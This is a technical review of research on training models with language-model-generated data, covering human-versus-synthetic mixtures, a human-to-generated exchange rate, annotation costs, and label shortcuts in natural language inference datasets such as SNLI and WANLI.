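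*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with a baseline of human answers in 13 languages. In every language, the models' answers were more alike than people's. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Using several models and many different prompts to write training data should therefore work better than sending one prompt to one model thousands of times.

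### Newer teachers

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to these early experiments. Four open models from 2024 and 2025 generated as many items as the human datasets contained, and RoBERTa-large was the classifier being trained. SST-5 uses film reviews like those in SST2 but has five grades of sentiment instead of two. The emotion scores measure the overlap between predicted and correct sets of emotions in tweets.

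| Source of training data | SST-5 accuracy | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | 38.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 43.0% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.3% | 38.4% |
| People | 58.1% | 59.0% |

Students trained on generated texts did at least 15 points worse on SST-5 and 18 points worse on emotions than students trained on human data. The SST-5 students trained on generated texts also did at least 13 points worse on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, so the advantage of human data was not just familiarity with one dataset. With five grades, the teacher also has to match where people draw the line between positive and very positive, and it may get this wrong in the same way every time.

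Lago and colleagues had removed near-copies, so these do not explain the gap. They often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many items as they kept, which makes writing new text less efficient. The items they kept were mostly easier for the student model to learn than human-written ones. However, the teacher models are small and far behind the best models of late 2026, which might write more convincing data.

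In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a classifier of student course feedback trained only on generated texts achieved about 52% of the performance of one trained on real texts. Training on generated texts first and real ones afterwards did as well as training on real ones alone, or slightly better. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found that generated and human items were about equally useful up to 100 items, but beyond that only more human items improved results much. Yousefiramandi and Cooney got their best results when 20% to 30% of the items were real, while training on generated patents alone failed badly.

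Training a classifier on text written by language models can still work better than using a large model directly as the classifier. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) trained a very simple classifier on texts written by several models, and it matched or beat the open language models on every task except sentiment. Ding and colleagues also found that GPT-3 classified sentiment far better than BERT did after training on reviews GPT-3 had written.

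Labelling existing text has worked better than writing new text, though results depend on the task. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), on checking compliance with accounting standards, compares 1,616 human-labelled pairs of texts with 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. For regulations absent from the training data, one type of student model found 48% of the relevant items when trained on the machine labels and 32% when trained on the human labels. For familiar regulations, the human labels gave slightly better results. All the confidence intervals overlap, so neither set of labels was clearly better, but the machine labels were a free by-product of other work.

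*Auto-Features* (2026) trained a student model to recognise car features in adverts, using labels from Google's Gemini. Measured against human labels, the student's F1 was 55.2% and Gemini's was 70.2%. Mistakes in the human labels partly explain the student's disagreement with them, since about a third of the disagreements that the researchers checked were human errors. When the researchers scored the student against Gemini's labels instead, its F1 rose to 68.4%. A team without human labels would have seen only this figure, which is 13 points higher than the student's score against human labels.

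A student trained on machine labels can also be less stable than its average score suggests. On political manifestos, Lu and Smith's student gave the same answer in all five training runs for 82% of the test texts when trained on gold labels, but for only 30% when trained on the larger teacher's labels. Substituting gold labels where the teacher was least confident raised agreement between the runs on this task but barely changed accuracy, so the teacher's confidence was evidently a poor guide to its mistakes.

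## Replacing human examples step by step in question answering and fact checking

Most of the comparisons so far are between a human dataset and a machine-made one. A team can also mix the two, but must then decide how many human items to keep. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced human items with generated ones step by step in eight datasets. Their student models' performance fell little until 90% of the items were generated, but fell much more when the last human items were replaced. Putting 125 human items back into a training set of 5,000 recovered most of that loss. They published the final version at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025.

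The advice to keep some human data is sound, but the reason for the sudden drop is less clear. The human examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, and the largest drop seems partly due to a fault in training.

### Writing items from evidence texts

Four of the datasets concern fact checking, where the student model takes an evidence text and a claim and predicts whether the text supports the claim. FEVER takes its evidence from Wikipedia, SciFact from scientific abstracts and Factify from news. WANLI consists of sentence pairs that GPT-3 wrote and crowd workers revised and labelled, so even its "human" items are partly machine-written. Ashok and May combine claims that the text contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts into a single "not supported" class.

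The other four datasets test question answering. CoQA consists of conversations about a passage, and the team used only the first question from each. QAConv covers emails, panel discussions and work chats, and FairytaleQA covers children's stories. ROPES is the hardest to answer by copying, because its questions require applying a general relationship given in the text, such as the effect of pollinators on flowers, to a new situation.

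Ashok and May gave GPT-3.5 an evidence text and three examples drawn at random from the human training data. The model then wrote a claim with a label, or a question with an answer. They generated one example for every human example, using the same evidence text. At first about 90% of GPT-3.5's claims were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the original datasets. They corrected this imbalance by naming the label in the prompt and showing only examples with that label.

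The student was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. It always took its test on items from the human dataset.

### From no generated items to nothing else

The total number of training items stayed constant as the generated share rose. The table gives the student's BLEU score (0 to 100) for the four question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | 0% generated | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
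|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.1 | 38.7 | 46.4 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairytaleQA | 39.3 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 67.2 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Replacing the first 90% of the human items lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and on ROPES the score rose by 4. Replacing the last 10% lowered scores by 4.6 to 26.3 points. The score in the CoQA row dips and then recovers, which suggests that chance can move a score by several points, so the small differences mean little. Fact checking showed the same pattern on most datasets, with smaller relative losses.

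The experiment doesn't establish that generated items are nearly as good as human ones when they make up less than 90% of the set. A set of 5,000 items that is 90% generated still contains 500 human items, and a student trained on those 500 alone might have scored almost as well. To measure what the generated items contribute, a team would have to compare training on 500 human items with training on the same 500 plus 4,500 generated ones. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for text classification and found that generated texts helped only where the human texts alone gave a fairly weak classifier.

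Ashok and May then looked more closely at training sets with little or no human data. They trained on 5,000 items, of which 250, 125 or none came from humans, and ran each mix three times. The table shows the average BLEU scores.

| Dataset | 250 human items | 125 human items | No human items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 30.3 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairytaleQA | 38.8 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv | 37.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
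| ROPES | 68.7 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

The students trained with 125 human items beat those trained with none in all twelve pairs of runs. Doubling the number to 250 helped only on FairytaleQA. Scores on CoQA fell, though the three runs with 125 human items there ranged from 30.4 to 42.8. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first hundred or so human items.

The pattern also held when Ashok and May changed the models and prompts. They tried GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teachers, and Mistral 7B and models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters as students. They also tried a prompt with three fixed examples whose reasoning they had written by hand. Every configuration scored lower with 100% generated data than with 95%. With 3,000 training items, 75 human ones were enough to help. With 1,000 items, the results were noisier and sometimes reversed. On fact-checking data in Arabic, Georgian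 and Indonesian, the sharp loss began at a different share of generated data in each language. All the teachers date from 2024 or earlier, so with a current model the drop might begin at a higher share of generated data or be smaller.

### An exchange rate between human and generated items

Suppose a team already has several thousand generated items and can afford either 200 human items or a larger number of generated ones. To compare the two purchases, Ashok and May trained students on purely generated sets of various sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

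y = a₀ + a₁ log(x)

Here x is the number of generated items, y is the score and log is the natural logarithm. On this curve, every doubling of the data adds the same amount, a₁ log 2. They then took a generated set of size n, added 200 human items and measured the new score, y*. Setting y equal to y* and solving for x gives the size of the purely generated set that should score the same:

x* = exp((y* − a₀) / a₁)

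The team would therefore need x* − n extra generated items to match the 200 human ones. If g is the gain over the curve's value at n, this can also be written as

x* − n = n × (exp(g / a₁) − 1)

The number of generated items needed to match a gain grows exponentially with the gain divided by the slope of the curve. If the curve is nearly flat, matching even a modest gain can take a huge number of generated items.

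Ashok and May repeated the calculation from several starting sizes. The table gives the median result, the range of the middle half of the results, and the median divided by 200.

| Dataset | Extra generated items needed | Middle half of results | Per human item |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 | 1 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 | 30 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 | 85 |
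| FairytaleQA | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 | 185 |

On WANLI, adding 200 human items helped as much as adding about 17,000 generated ones, or 85 per human item. A team starting with 5,000 generated items would need a set 4.4 times as large to get the same benefit. The negative figures for FEVER come from cases where the set with human items scored below the fitted curve. Scores on FEVER level off early, and after that neither kind of item raises them much.

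The exchange rate leads directly to a break-even price. If a human item costs h and a generated item costs s, the human items are the cheaper way to get the improvement on WANLI when

200h < 17,000s, or h < 85s

If a generated item costs one cent, human items are worth buying at any price below 85 cents.

Ashok and May reverse the price ratio when they write that human annotation is more cost-effective if a generated item costs more than 73 times as much as a human one. Their appendix counts the generated items needed to match 200 human ones, so a human item can cost many times more than a generated one and still be the better purchase. The number 73 doesn't match the appendix either, since it implies 14,600 extra items. The appendix gives a mean of 17,671 and a median of 16,905, which are ratios of 88 and 85.

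Real prices fall close to this threshold. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated prices for preference items, each of which is a conversation with two possible replies and a judgement of which is better. A human item costs $1.30 by their estimate and a generated one 1.0 to 1.9 cents, so the human item costs 67 to 127 times as much. For labels on TikTok comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports 8.3 cents for a person and about 0.1 cents for GPT-5.2, a ratio of around 80. At ratios like these, the two purchases would cost about the same on WANLI, while human items would be better value on FairytaleQA and generated ones on ROPES and FEVER. But writing a claim or a question takes a different amount of work from either of these tasks, so a team should put its own prices into the formula.

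### Why the fairy-tale figure is an extrapolation

For FairytaleQA, Ashok and May give a figure of 200,000 extra generated items in their main text and a mean of 281,951 in their appendix. The dataset has only about 10,000 human questions, and they generated one item for each, so they never trained on close to 200,000 generated items. They got the figure by extending the fitted curve far beyond the data.

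Small errors in the curve's slope have a large effect at that distance. Suppose that doubling the generated data adds 0.5 points, and that adding 200 human items to 3,000 generated ones adds 3 points. Matching this gain with generated data alone takes six doublings, or 192,000 items in total. If each doubling really adds 0.4 points, it takes seven and a half doublings, or about 543,000 items. A difference of a tenth of a point per doubling, which would be hard to detect in a few training runs, nearly triples the number of items needed.

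The curve may also have the wrong shape, because a logarithm rises forever, while a student's score usually levels off and can fall. In a test on questions about stories, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* that larger generated sets gave worse results than smaller ones. If FairytaleQA scores level off below what the student reaches with human items, no number of generated items will match the human ones. Ashok and May advise against taking the figure literally and suggest that human items may allow a level of performance that generated data cannot reach. A nearly flat curve over a limited range of sizes can't establish this, though it may be true.

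### What the human items may be teaching

In the main experiment, the human training items and the test items came from the same project. Adding 125 of the human items shows the student model how long the answers should be, which parts of a passage the questions concern and how the project's annotators distinguished supported from unsupported claims. The student may need to learn these conventions to score well, but they are not necessarily something that only people can supply.

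Ashok and May tested part of this by training student models on two fact-checking datasets and evaluating them on a third. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test dataset | 0% generated | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 70.0 | 65.9 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| FEVER | 83.0 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 76.0 |
| SciFact | 71.8 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 64.4 |

Human items still gave results 5.6 to 7.4 points higher, so their advantage doesn't come only from familiarity with the test dataset. But performance no longer dropped suddenly at the end. Replacing the last quarter of the human items lowered performance by 0.5 to 2.9 points, no more than expected from a steady decline. Ashok and May conclude that a small amount of human data has its outsized effect only when it comes from the same dataset as the test. The 125 items therefore seem to teach the student more about the test dataset than about the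 task in general. However, the experiment covered only fact checking, and question answering gives a student more chances to get the format wrong.

The student may also have left many CoQA questions blank when trained only on generated data, which would help explain why the drop was largest there. Its BERTScore, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 85.4 with 90% generated data to 52.8 with 100%. On the other three datasets the score never fell below 87 in this experiment, so wordy or wrong answers don't normally score as low as 52.8. A blank answer would score zero, so a student that left two fifths of the questions blank and did as well as usual on the rest would average about 53.

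Another of their measures supports this. It counts how often either the student's answer or the gold answer contains the other, checking in only one direction. It stayed at 58.2% while exact matches fell from 36.2% to 13.6%. If it checks whether the gold answer contains the student's, blanks would count as successes, because software normally treats an empty string as part of every string. If it checks whether the student's answer contains the gold one, many of the student's answers were correct but had extra words. Anyone with the student's answers could find out which explanation is right in a few minutes.

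The training settings make a breakdown plausible. Ashok and May trained the question-answering students with a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand times the rate they used for fact checking and a hundred times the rate Zhu, Lin and colleagues used with a similar method. A high learning rate can make training unstable. On CoQA, BERTScore was also only about 60 in all three runs with 250 human items, so the problem also occurred with some human data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, which compared the two kinds of data for classification in many languages, found that students trained on human items had fewer failed runs and were less sensitive to training settings. A few human items may therefore help partly by making training more stable.

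This explanation works less well for ROPES. Exact matches fell from 70.6% to 60.8% when the last human items were replaced, and both containment measures fell by similar amounts, but BERTScore stayed above 95. The student apparently still gave the right kind of answer but was wrong more often. ROPES questions require applying a general rule to a new case, and GPT-3.5 may have written too many questions that a student could answer by copying from the passage. If so, the student learned from the human items what kind of reasoning the task requires, which is more valuable than learning to keep answers short.

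### How the generated items differed

Ashok and May compared GPT-3.5's items with the human ones. On all the question-answering datasets, GPT-3.5's questions and answers were longer. Its items also shared more word sequences with the evidence text, while people more often rephrased what they had read. Ashok and May measured this overlap by calculating the BLEU score between each item and every sentence in its evidence text and keeping the highest.

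They used the best-matching sentence as a rough guide to where in the text an item came from. People tended to ask about the beginning, while GPT-3.5's questions were spread more evenly. The even spread may have been a handicap in this experiment, because the test questions also came from people who favoured the beginning, and a student model trained on human items can learn to prioritise that part. Even coverage is probably an advantage for a company whose users ask about every page of a manual.

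The generated claims made worse training data than the human ones, even though fewer of them were duplicates. About 20% of the human claims in FEVER were duplicates, compared with 5.5% of the generated ones. In SciFact the figures were 9.9% and zero. Lack of variety, which explained some of the losses in text classification, is therefore a poor explanation here.

Wrong labels could be part of the reason, since Ashok and May judged the generated items mainly by their variety. But a teacher model can label claims correctly. For *SynClaimEval* (2025), a study of fact checking with long documents, three annotators checked generated claims against their sources and agreed with 97% to 99% of the assigned labels. A correctly labelled false claim may still be poor training material if it is much more obviously false than the ones people write.

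### Human work in the "purely synthetic" data

The datasets with 100% generated items still depended heavily on human work. People had chosen the evidence texts, and Ashok and May took the proportion of true claims from the human labels. The prompts also contained human items, three drawn at random for each generated item. Because there were as many generated items as human ones, the chance that a given human item never appeared in a prompt was about e⁻³, or 5%. Roughly 95% of the human training items therefore appeared in the GPT-3.5 prompts for generating their replacements.

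A team starting without a dataset could not do this. It might write three examples by hand and use them in every prompt, as Ashok and May did in their test with written-out reasoning. The drop at the end also appeared in that test, so the large supply of examples does not explain the main result. But because of that supply, the scores for purely generated data are probably higher than a team starting from nothing would get.

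A better experiment would keep 4,875 generated items fixed and vary only the other 125. One group of student models would get human items from the test dataset, and another would get items that other people had written about the same texts. A third would get generated items edited to match the test dataset in answer length, wording and position in the text. The team would test every student on the original test set and on new questions from people outside the project, with judges who accept any correct answer. If the edited items worked as well as the human ones, the benefit of human items would come from their format and style. If both groups of human items helped on the new questions and the edited items did not, people would be adding something the teacher model lacked.

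### Other experiments with mixtures

Zhu, Lin and colleagues also replaced human examples with generated ones while keeping the total fixed, but found no range in which performance stayed level. They used about 22,000 questions about stories and 20,000 short stories to complete, and trained three student models with between 124 million and 8 billion parameters. Performance fell gradually as the generated share rose, with a visible decline when only 10% of the examples were generated.

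The two findings may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhu, Lin and colleagues used test loss, which depends on the probability that the student assigns to the exact words of the human answer. Suppose this probability falls from 90% to 60% as generated items replace human ones. The loss gets worse, but the student still gives the same answer, so its BLEU score doesn't change. Test loss is therefore more sensitive to gradual changes in style, which a user who only reads the answers wouldn't notice until the student's preferred answer changed.

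They also ran the comparison missing from Ashok and May's main experiment by starting with about 2,200 human questions and adding generated ones. The added questions improved the students at first, but the 1-billion-parameter student got worse when generated items reached about 80% of the total. On story completion, results gradually worsened as more generated items were added. The generated items probably did more harm there because the stories differed noticeably from the human ones in length and content.

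Banerjee and colleagues compared equally priced mixtures of human and generated preference data for training models to give helpful replies or summarise posts. They scored each student by how often a judge model rated its answer above a reference answer. On helpfulness, generated data did at least as well as human data at budgets of $1,000 or less, but its benefit levelled off after a few hundred dollars. At $13,000, human data did better for two of the three students. On summarisation, generated data did better at every budget tested.

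The team then divided $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human items. Generated items were so cheap that they still made up 56% to 87% of the helpfulness data. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on summarisation, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data and 72% for the best generated set.

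These mixtures all contained thousands of human items, so they don't test the effect of adding only 125. They do show that human items can fail to help even when, as with the summarisation data, they come from the same collection as the test. The judge model chose the better answer and gave no direct credit for resembling the reference, which removes one advantage human items had in Ashok and May's tests. Small human sets also didn't help on their own. One student, Qwen 2.5 7B, won 41% of summarisation comparisons before training and 20% to 33% after training on 76 to 769 human items.

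Human examples can also be harder to learn from. *MolmoWeb* (2026) trained a model to operate websites, and the model learned more from generated demonstrations than from human demonstrations of the same tasks. The team suspects that the human data had limited benefits partly because it was inconsistent. For example, people scrolled by varying amounts, while the generated demonstrations always scrolled by one full screen.

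## Sentence pairs for inference: shortcuts in human-written and machine-written data

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails or contradicts another, the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is. If the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, the label is neutral. The fact-checking datasets that Ashok and May used pose much the same problem.

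Crowd-written data for this task contains shortcuts, which are surface clues that let a model predict the label without understanding the task. GPT-4 and two other models, given the crowd workers' instructions, wrote sentences with even stronger shortcuts. The partly machine-written WANLI dataset has weaker ones, and a student model trained on it did better on outside tests.

### Guessing the label from half of the pair

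For SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, crowd workers read the caption of a photo and wrote three other captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced about 550,000 training pairs. MultiNLI, a later dataset with 393,000 pairs, used a similar method on several kinds of text.

To look for shortcuts, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, unless the hypotheses contain shortcuts. On SNLI it was right 67.0% of the time, against 34.3% for the most common label. On MultiNLI it was right about 53% of the time, against 35%.

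One set of SNLI captions shows how this is possible. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Label | Hypothesis | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Vague wording ("at least", "people") |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | An added purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Negation |

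A reader who can't see the premise can still guess all three labels. A quick way to write a true caption is to make the premise vaguer, for instance by changing "dog" to "animal". Adding a motive that the photo can't confirm makes a caption neutral, and adding "not" or "nobody" makes it false. Workers also often wrote that people were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example changed two dogs running through a field to "animals outdoors" for the true caption, and added a stick for the dogs to catch in the neutral one.

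The labels in the table are all correct. A shortcut is a property of the whole dataset, so a team can check each item, find every label right, and still miss it.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Shortcuts probably don't account for the whole gap, since the hard pairs would also include any mislabelled or ambiguous ones.

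### The same instructions given to language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for SNLI premises, as crowd workers had done for the original dataset. The models got the workers' instructions, including the example about dogs, plus a required output format. Each model wrote three hypotheses per premise for a third of the training premises and all the evaluation premises, producing 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model.

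The researchers checked 300 pairs from each source by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of the crowd workers', 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

They then trained BERT on each source's hypotheses alone and tested it on the hypotheses from every source. The table gives its accuracy. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

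| BERT trained on hypotheses by | Tested on crowd | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

GPT-4's data had the most accurate labels but also the strongest shortcuts. BERT predicted the correct label for 96% of GPT-4's hypotheses without seeing the premises. The classifier trained on the crowd's hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on the crowd's own (72%), so GPT-4 seems to have produced many of the same patterns as the workers, and more consistently.

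GPT-4 also had its own stock phrases. Given a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool" as the false caption. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its 44,543 contradictions, or over a fifth. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. Some of the words that gave away the label came from the example in the prompt. In Mistral's data, 99% of the hypotheses containing a capitalised "There" were entailments, and the example of a true caption begins "There are". In Llama's data, every hypothesis with a capitalised "Someone" was neutral.

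In an extended version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a simple classifier exploited these habits by looking for only ten words, scoring over 60% on each of the machine-written datasets. On the crowd-written data, a ten-word classifier barely beat always guessing the most common label. The extended version also found similar gender stereotypes in both kinds of data. Women were associated with make-up and yoga in the crowd's hypotheses, and with ovens and shopping in GPT-4's.

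The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. SNLI had many workers, and its guidelines told them not to reuse the same sentence. The models handled each premise separately, so GPT-4 had no record of the thousands of times it had already written about a pool. This repetition is an extreme case of the low variety that also weakened generated texts in other classification tasks. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt and did not filter the output, so their results show what happens when a team gives a model the crowd's instructions and changes nothing else. They also did not train a student model on complete pairs, so it is unclear how much the shortcuts would have harmed one.

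### Why a high score may not carry over

Suppose a student relies on a shortcut for a share s of the items, and the shortcut gives the right label for a fraction a of them. If the student gets a fraction c of the remaining items right, then

accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × c

With s = 0.6, a = 0.95 and c = 0.8, the student scores 89%. On pairs from another source, the same clue may be no better than a guess among three labels. Then a falls to one third and overall accuracy falls to 52%, although the student does as well as before on the items where it compares the sentences. The student might, for example, mark "The children are sleeping" as a contradiction even if the premise describes children asleep in a tent.

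A test set taken from the same data gives no warning, because the shortcut works equally well there.

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues found a loss of this kind with human data in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025). They fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI pairs, which raised its accuracy on SNLI from 82.4% to 92.6%. On six difficult tests from other sources, its average fell from 76.9% to 65.9%. Shortcuts may not be the only reason, since SNLI consists of short photo captions, from which a model learns little about other kinds of text.

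### How people and GPT-3 made WANLI

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built *WANLI* by having a language model do most of the writing and people judge the results. They first trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and selected the quarter of the pairs on which its confidence in the right answer varied most during training. These pairs tend to require comparing the two sentences, because a model learns pairs with an obvious clue early and stays confident about them.

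For each such pair, the team found four others with the same label and similar RoBERTa representations. These groups often shared a type of reasoning. In one group, the hypothesis stated the complement of the percentage in the premise, as when a 5% chance of having no defect implies a 95% chance of having one. The team then prompted GPT-3 with the five pairs to generate another like them. For this group, it generated the premise that 1% of the seats were vacant and the hypothesis that 99% were occupied.

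GPT-3 wrote 372,404 pairs. After removing obvious failures, such as pairs of identical sentences, the team kept the half on which RoBERTa was least settled. They measured this with

σ = max over labels y of the standard deviation of p₁(y), …, p₅(y)

where pₑ(y) is the probability that RoBERTa gave to label y after training round e. If its probability for "entailment" went 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3, the standard deviation would be 0.23. For a pair on which it never wavered, σ would be close to zero. The filter doesn't need to know the right label, which was useful because nobody had labelled the new pairs yet.

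Two Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each of 118,724 pairs. Each worker could label the pair, with or without revising it first, or discard it. The finished dataset has 107,885 pairs, of which 102,885 are for training.

### Results on outside tests

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI or WANLI and tested it on eight datasets made independently of both. They also trained it on a WANLI-sized subset of MultiNLI, made up of the pairs on which the model's predictions had varied most. The table gives accuracy in percent.

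| Outside test | MultiNLI, 393,000 pairs | MultiNLI, 103,000 hard pairs | WANLI, 103,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied linguistic problems (Diagnostics) | 68.5 | 65.0 | 72.7 |
| Misleading word overlap (HANS) | 78.1 | 74.9 | 89.3 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 52.7 | 54.4 | 81.4 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 56.1 | 62.3 | 67.3 |
| Questions and answers as statements (NQ-NLI) | 62.3 | 62.1 | 64.2 |
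| Pairs written to fool models (ANLI) | 32.4 | 32.7 | 41.1 |
| Fact-checking claims (FEVER-NLI) | 68.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Four entailment tests (BIG-Bench) | 64.7 | 68.8 | 85.2 |

Training on WANLI gave the highest score on all eight test sets, with about a quarter of the data. An appendix gives lower WANLI scores for QNLI (76.8) and BIG-Bench (75.4), so the size of the two largest gains is uncertain, but WANLI is still ahead on both. The middle column shows that GPT-3's imitations of hard human-written pairs, after filtering and labelling, were better training data than the hard pairs themselves.

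On MultiNLI's test set, however, the model trained on WANLI scored about 80% and the model trained on MultiNLI about 90%. A team that tested only on MultiNLI would have rejected WANLI, even though it worked better on almost every other test.

WANLI still contains shortcuts. On a version with equal numbers of each label, a classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 41.6%, compared with 49.6% on MultiNLI cut to the same size. Random guessing among the three labels would score 33.3%, so the classifier's advantage over chance was about half as large on WANLI. A classifier that saw only the premises scored 42.9% on WANLI, where GPT-3 wrote a new premise for each pair. MultiNLI cannot have this shortcut because each of its premises appears once with every label. Words such as "second" and "was" also became weak clues to the label in WANLI, for no obvious reason.

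### What the workers contributed

The workers did very little writing. Only 3.54% of the final pairs contain a revision, because the team kept a revision only if both workers had made one. In trials where workers had more freedom to rewrite, they often brought back the familiar shortcuts.

The workers' labels mattered much more. The team had selected equal numbers of pairs generated as entailments, neutral pairs and contradictions, but workers labelled only 15% of the final pairs as contradictions. Even if all of these came from the third generated as contradictions, more than half of that third was relabelled or discarded. The intended labels would therefore have been badly wrong for this class.

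The correct label was not always clear. Two workers agreed with a kappa of 0.60, and when two of the researchers relabelled 80 disputed pairs, they agreed with each other on only 49%. One such pair had the premise that violent crime had fallen by "almost half" and the hypothesis that it had not fallen by half.

Human review was also the expensive part, at about $28,500 (12 cents per worker per pair), or 42 times the $677.89 spent on GPT-3's output. Liu and colleagues could not afford to repeat the process with individual steps removed, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from human labels and how much from the choice of examples or the filter. The same uncertainty affects the exchange rate that Ashok and May measured on WANLI, because that dataset's "human" items came from this process.

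### Filtering and balancing the data

A filter can remove items with known clues. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, measured how strongly a feature, such as a word, goes with a label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of items with the feature, p̂ is the share of them with the label, and p₀ is the share expected without a shortcut, one third for three labels. If 150 of 300 hypotheses with the word "couch" are contradictions, z is 6.1, far higher than chance would produce. The filter builds a new dataset in batches and rejects items whose features are already too strongly associated with their label.

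Wu and colleagues first generated pairs with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on SNLI. Its output reproduced so many of the crowd workers' patterns that the filter removed about 85% of it. They then trained the model to avoid these patterns and combined its filtered pairs with filtered human ones. The student's accuracy on SNLI's hard pairs rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, but its accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 90.5% to 88.1%.

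Deleting items can also create a new shortcut. If a team removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear only in entailments and neutral pairs. Gururangan and colleagues point out this problem and suggest balancing the clues across labels instead.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used GPT-5 mini to change each premise just enough to change the label, while keeping the hypothesis the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for example, it rewrote the premise so that the boys' trampoline was inside. Two models had to approve each new pair. In SNLI, every hypothesis with the words "nobody is" was a contradiction, compared with half of them in the balanced validation set.

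A small student model trained on SNLI got both the original and the altered pair right in 63.5% of cases. Further training on balanced pairs mixed with ordinary SNLI pairs raised this to 81.0% and lowered ordinary SNLI accuracy by only one point, to 88.4%. But the same process produced the altered pairs for training and testing, so the model may have learned to recognise GPT-5 mini's edits. A test on pairs from another source would show whether the gain holds there.

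Another approach changes the training instead of the data. In product-of-experts training, a hypothesis-only model makes predictions alongside the student, and the pairs it already gets right count for less. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), leaving out this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. However, an ordinary SNLI test is a poor measure of the benefit because the shortcuts work there too.

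### Varying the prompt

Stacey and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. They replaced up to 1,500 of their 10,000 human-written SNLI pairs with generated ones on a range of subjects. They used one prompt to request short, simple pairs and another to request a four-sentence premise with a hypothesis that depended on several parts of it. The table gives average accuracy on the harder and the easier outside tests, in percent.

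| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | Command R | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 64.8 / 83.0 | – | 76.9 / 79.2 |
| Human pairs only | 59.6 / 79.6 | 59.5 / 82.5 | 65.9 / 81.4 |
| With short, simple pairs | 58.8 / 83.3 | 56.5 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 83.6 |
| With long, complex pairs | 60.9 / 82.2 | 58.2 / 83.8 | 68.7 / 83.5 |

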